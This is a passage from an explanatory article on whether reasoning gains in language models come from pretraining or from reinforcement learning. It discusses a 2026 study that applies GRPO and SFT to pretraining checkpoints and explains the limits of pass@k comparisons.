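$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5 percent here. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after millions of examples. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised accuracy to 100 percent, and the answers grew longer.

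Suppose the model generates many answers, keeps the correct ones and learns to reproduce that mixture. The odds of a stepwise answer double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3, because the stepwise answers are always right and the guesses are right half the time. After ten rounds, more than 99 percent of answers show the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model, provided that stepwise examples are not vanishingly rare.

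The rise from 50 to 100 percent depended on worked examples in the pretraining data, although subtracting the base score from the final score would attribute all of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5's gains from post-training may also have depended on pretraining. Its base model had trained on code and could solve over 90 percent of HumanEval problems within 100 attempts before post-training made its first attempts reliable.

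### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) addressed the dispute more directly in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved at successive points in pretraining. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20 percent of them math. They then trained three copies of each checkpoint: one with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers; one with SFT on worked solutions; and one with SFT followed by GRPO.

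Reinforcement learning helped surprisingly early in pretraining. Applied after only 4 billion tokens, it raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2 to about 18 percent, although some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning, without training on any worked solutions other than the model's own.

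The order of training affected whether the range of solvable problems grew. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model, but when applied after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, the pattern Yue and colleagues had emphasized. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving fewer new ones to find through reinforcement learning.

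The rise in pass@32 doesn't settle the dispute, however. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 10 percent brings that figure to 97 percent, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Distinguishing a new skill from a rarely used one would take many more attempts. The base checkpoints also needed eight examples in the prompt, while the trained models had learned the answer format, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

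The study's results on the harder MATH problems are the most relevant to Llama 2. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on these problems, and the researchers tried two changes to pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in math and reasoning to the original model's pretraining substantially increased the improvement from reinforcement learning.

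Pretraining data can therefore affect both a model's score before post-training and how much post-training adds. If the same holds for models the size of Llama 2 70B, comparing base scores understates the effect of pretraining, because pretraining also accounts for some of the difference in post-training gains. The experiments only covered models up to 4 billion parameters and used unusually math-heavy data, so the size of this effect in 2023 models is unknown.
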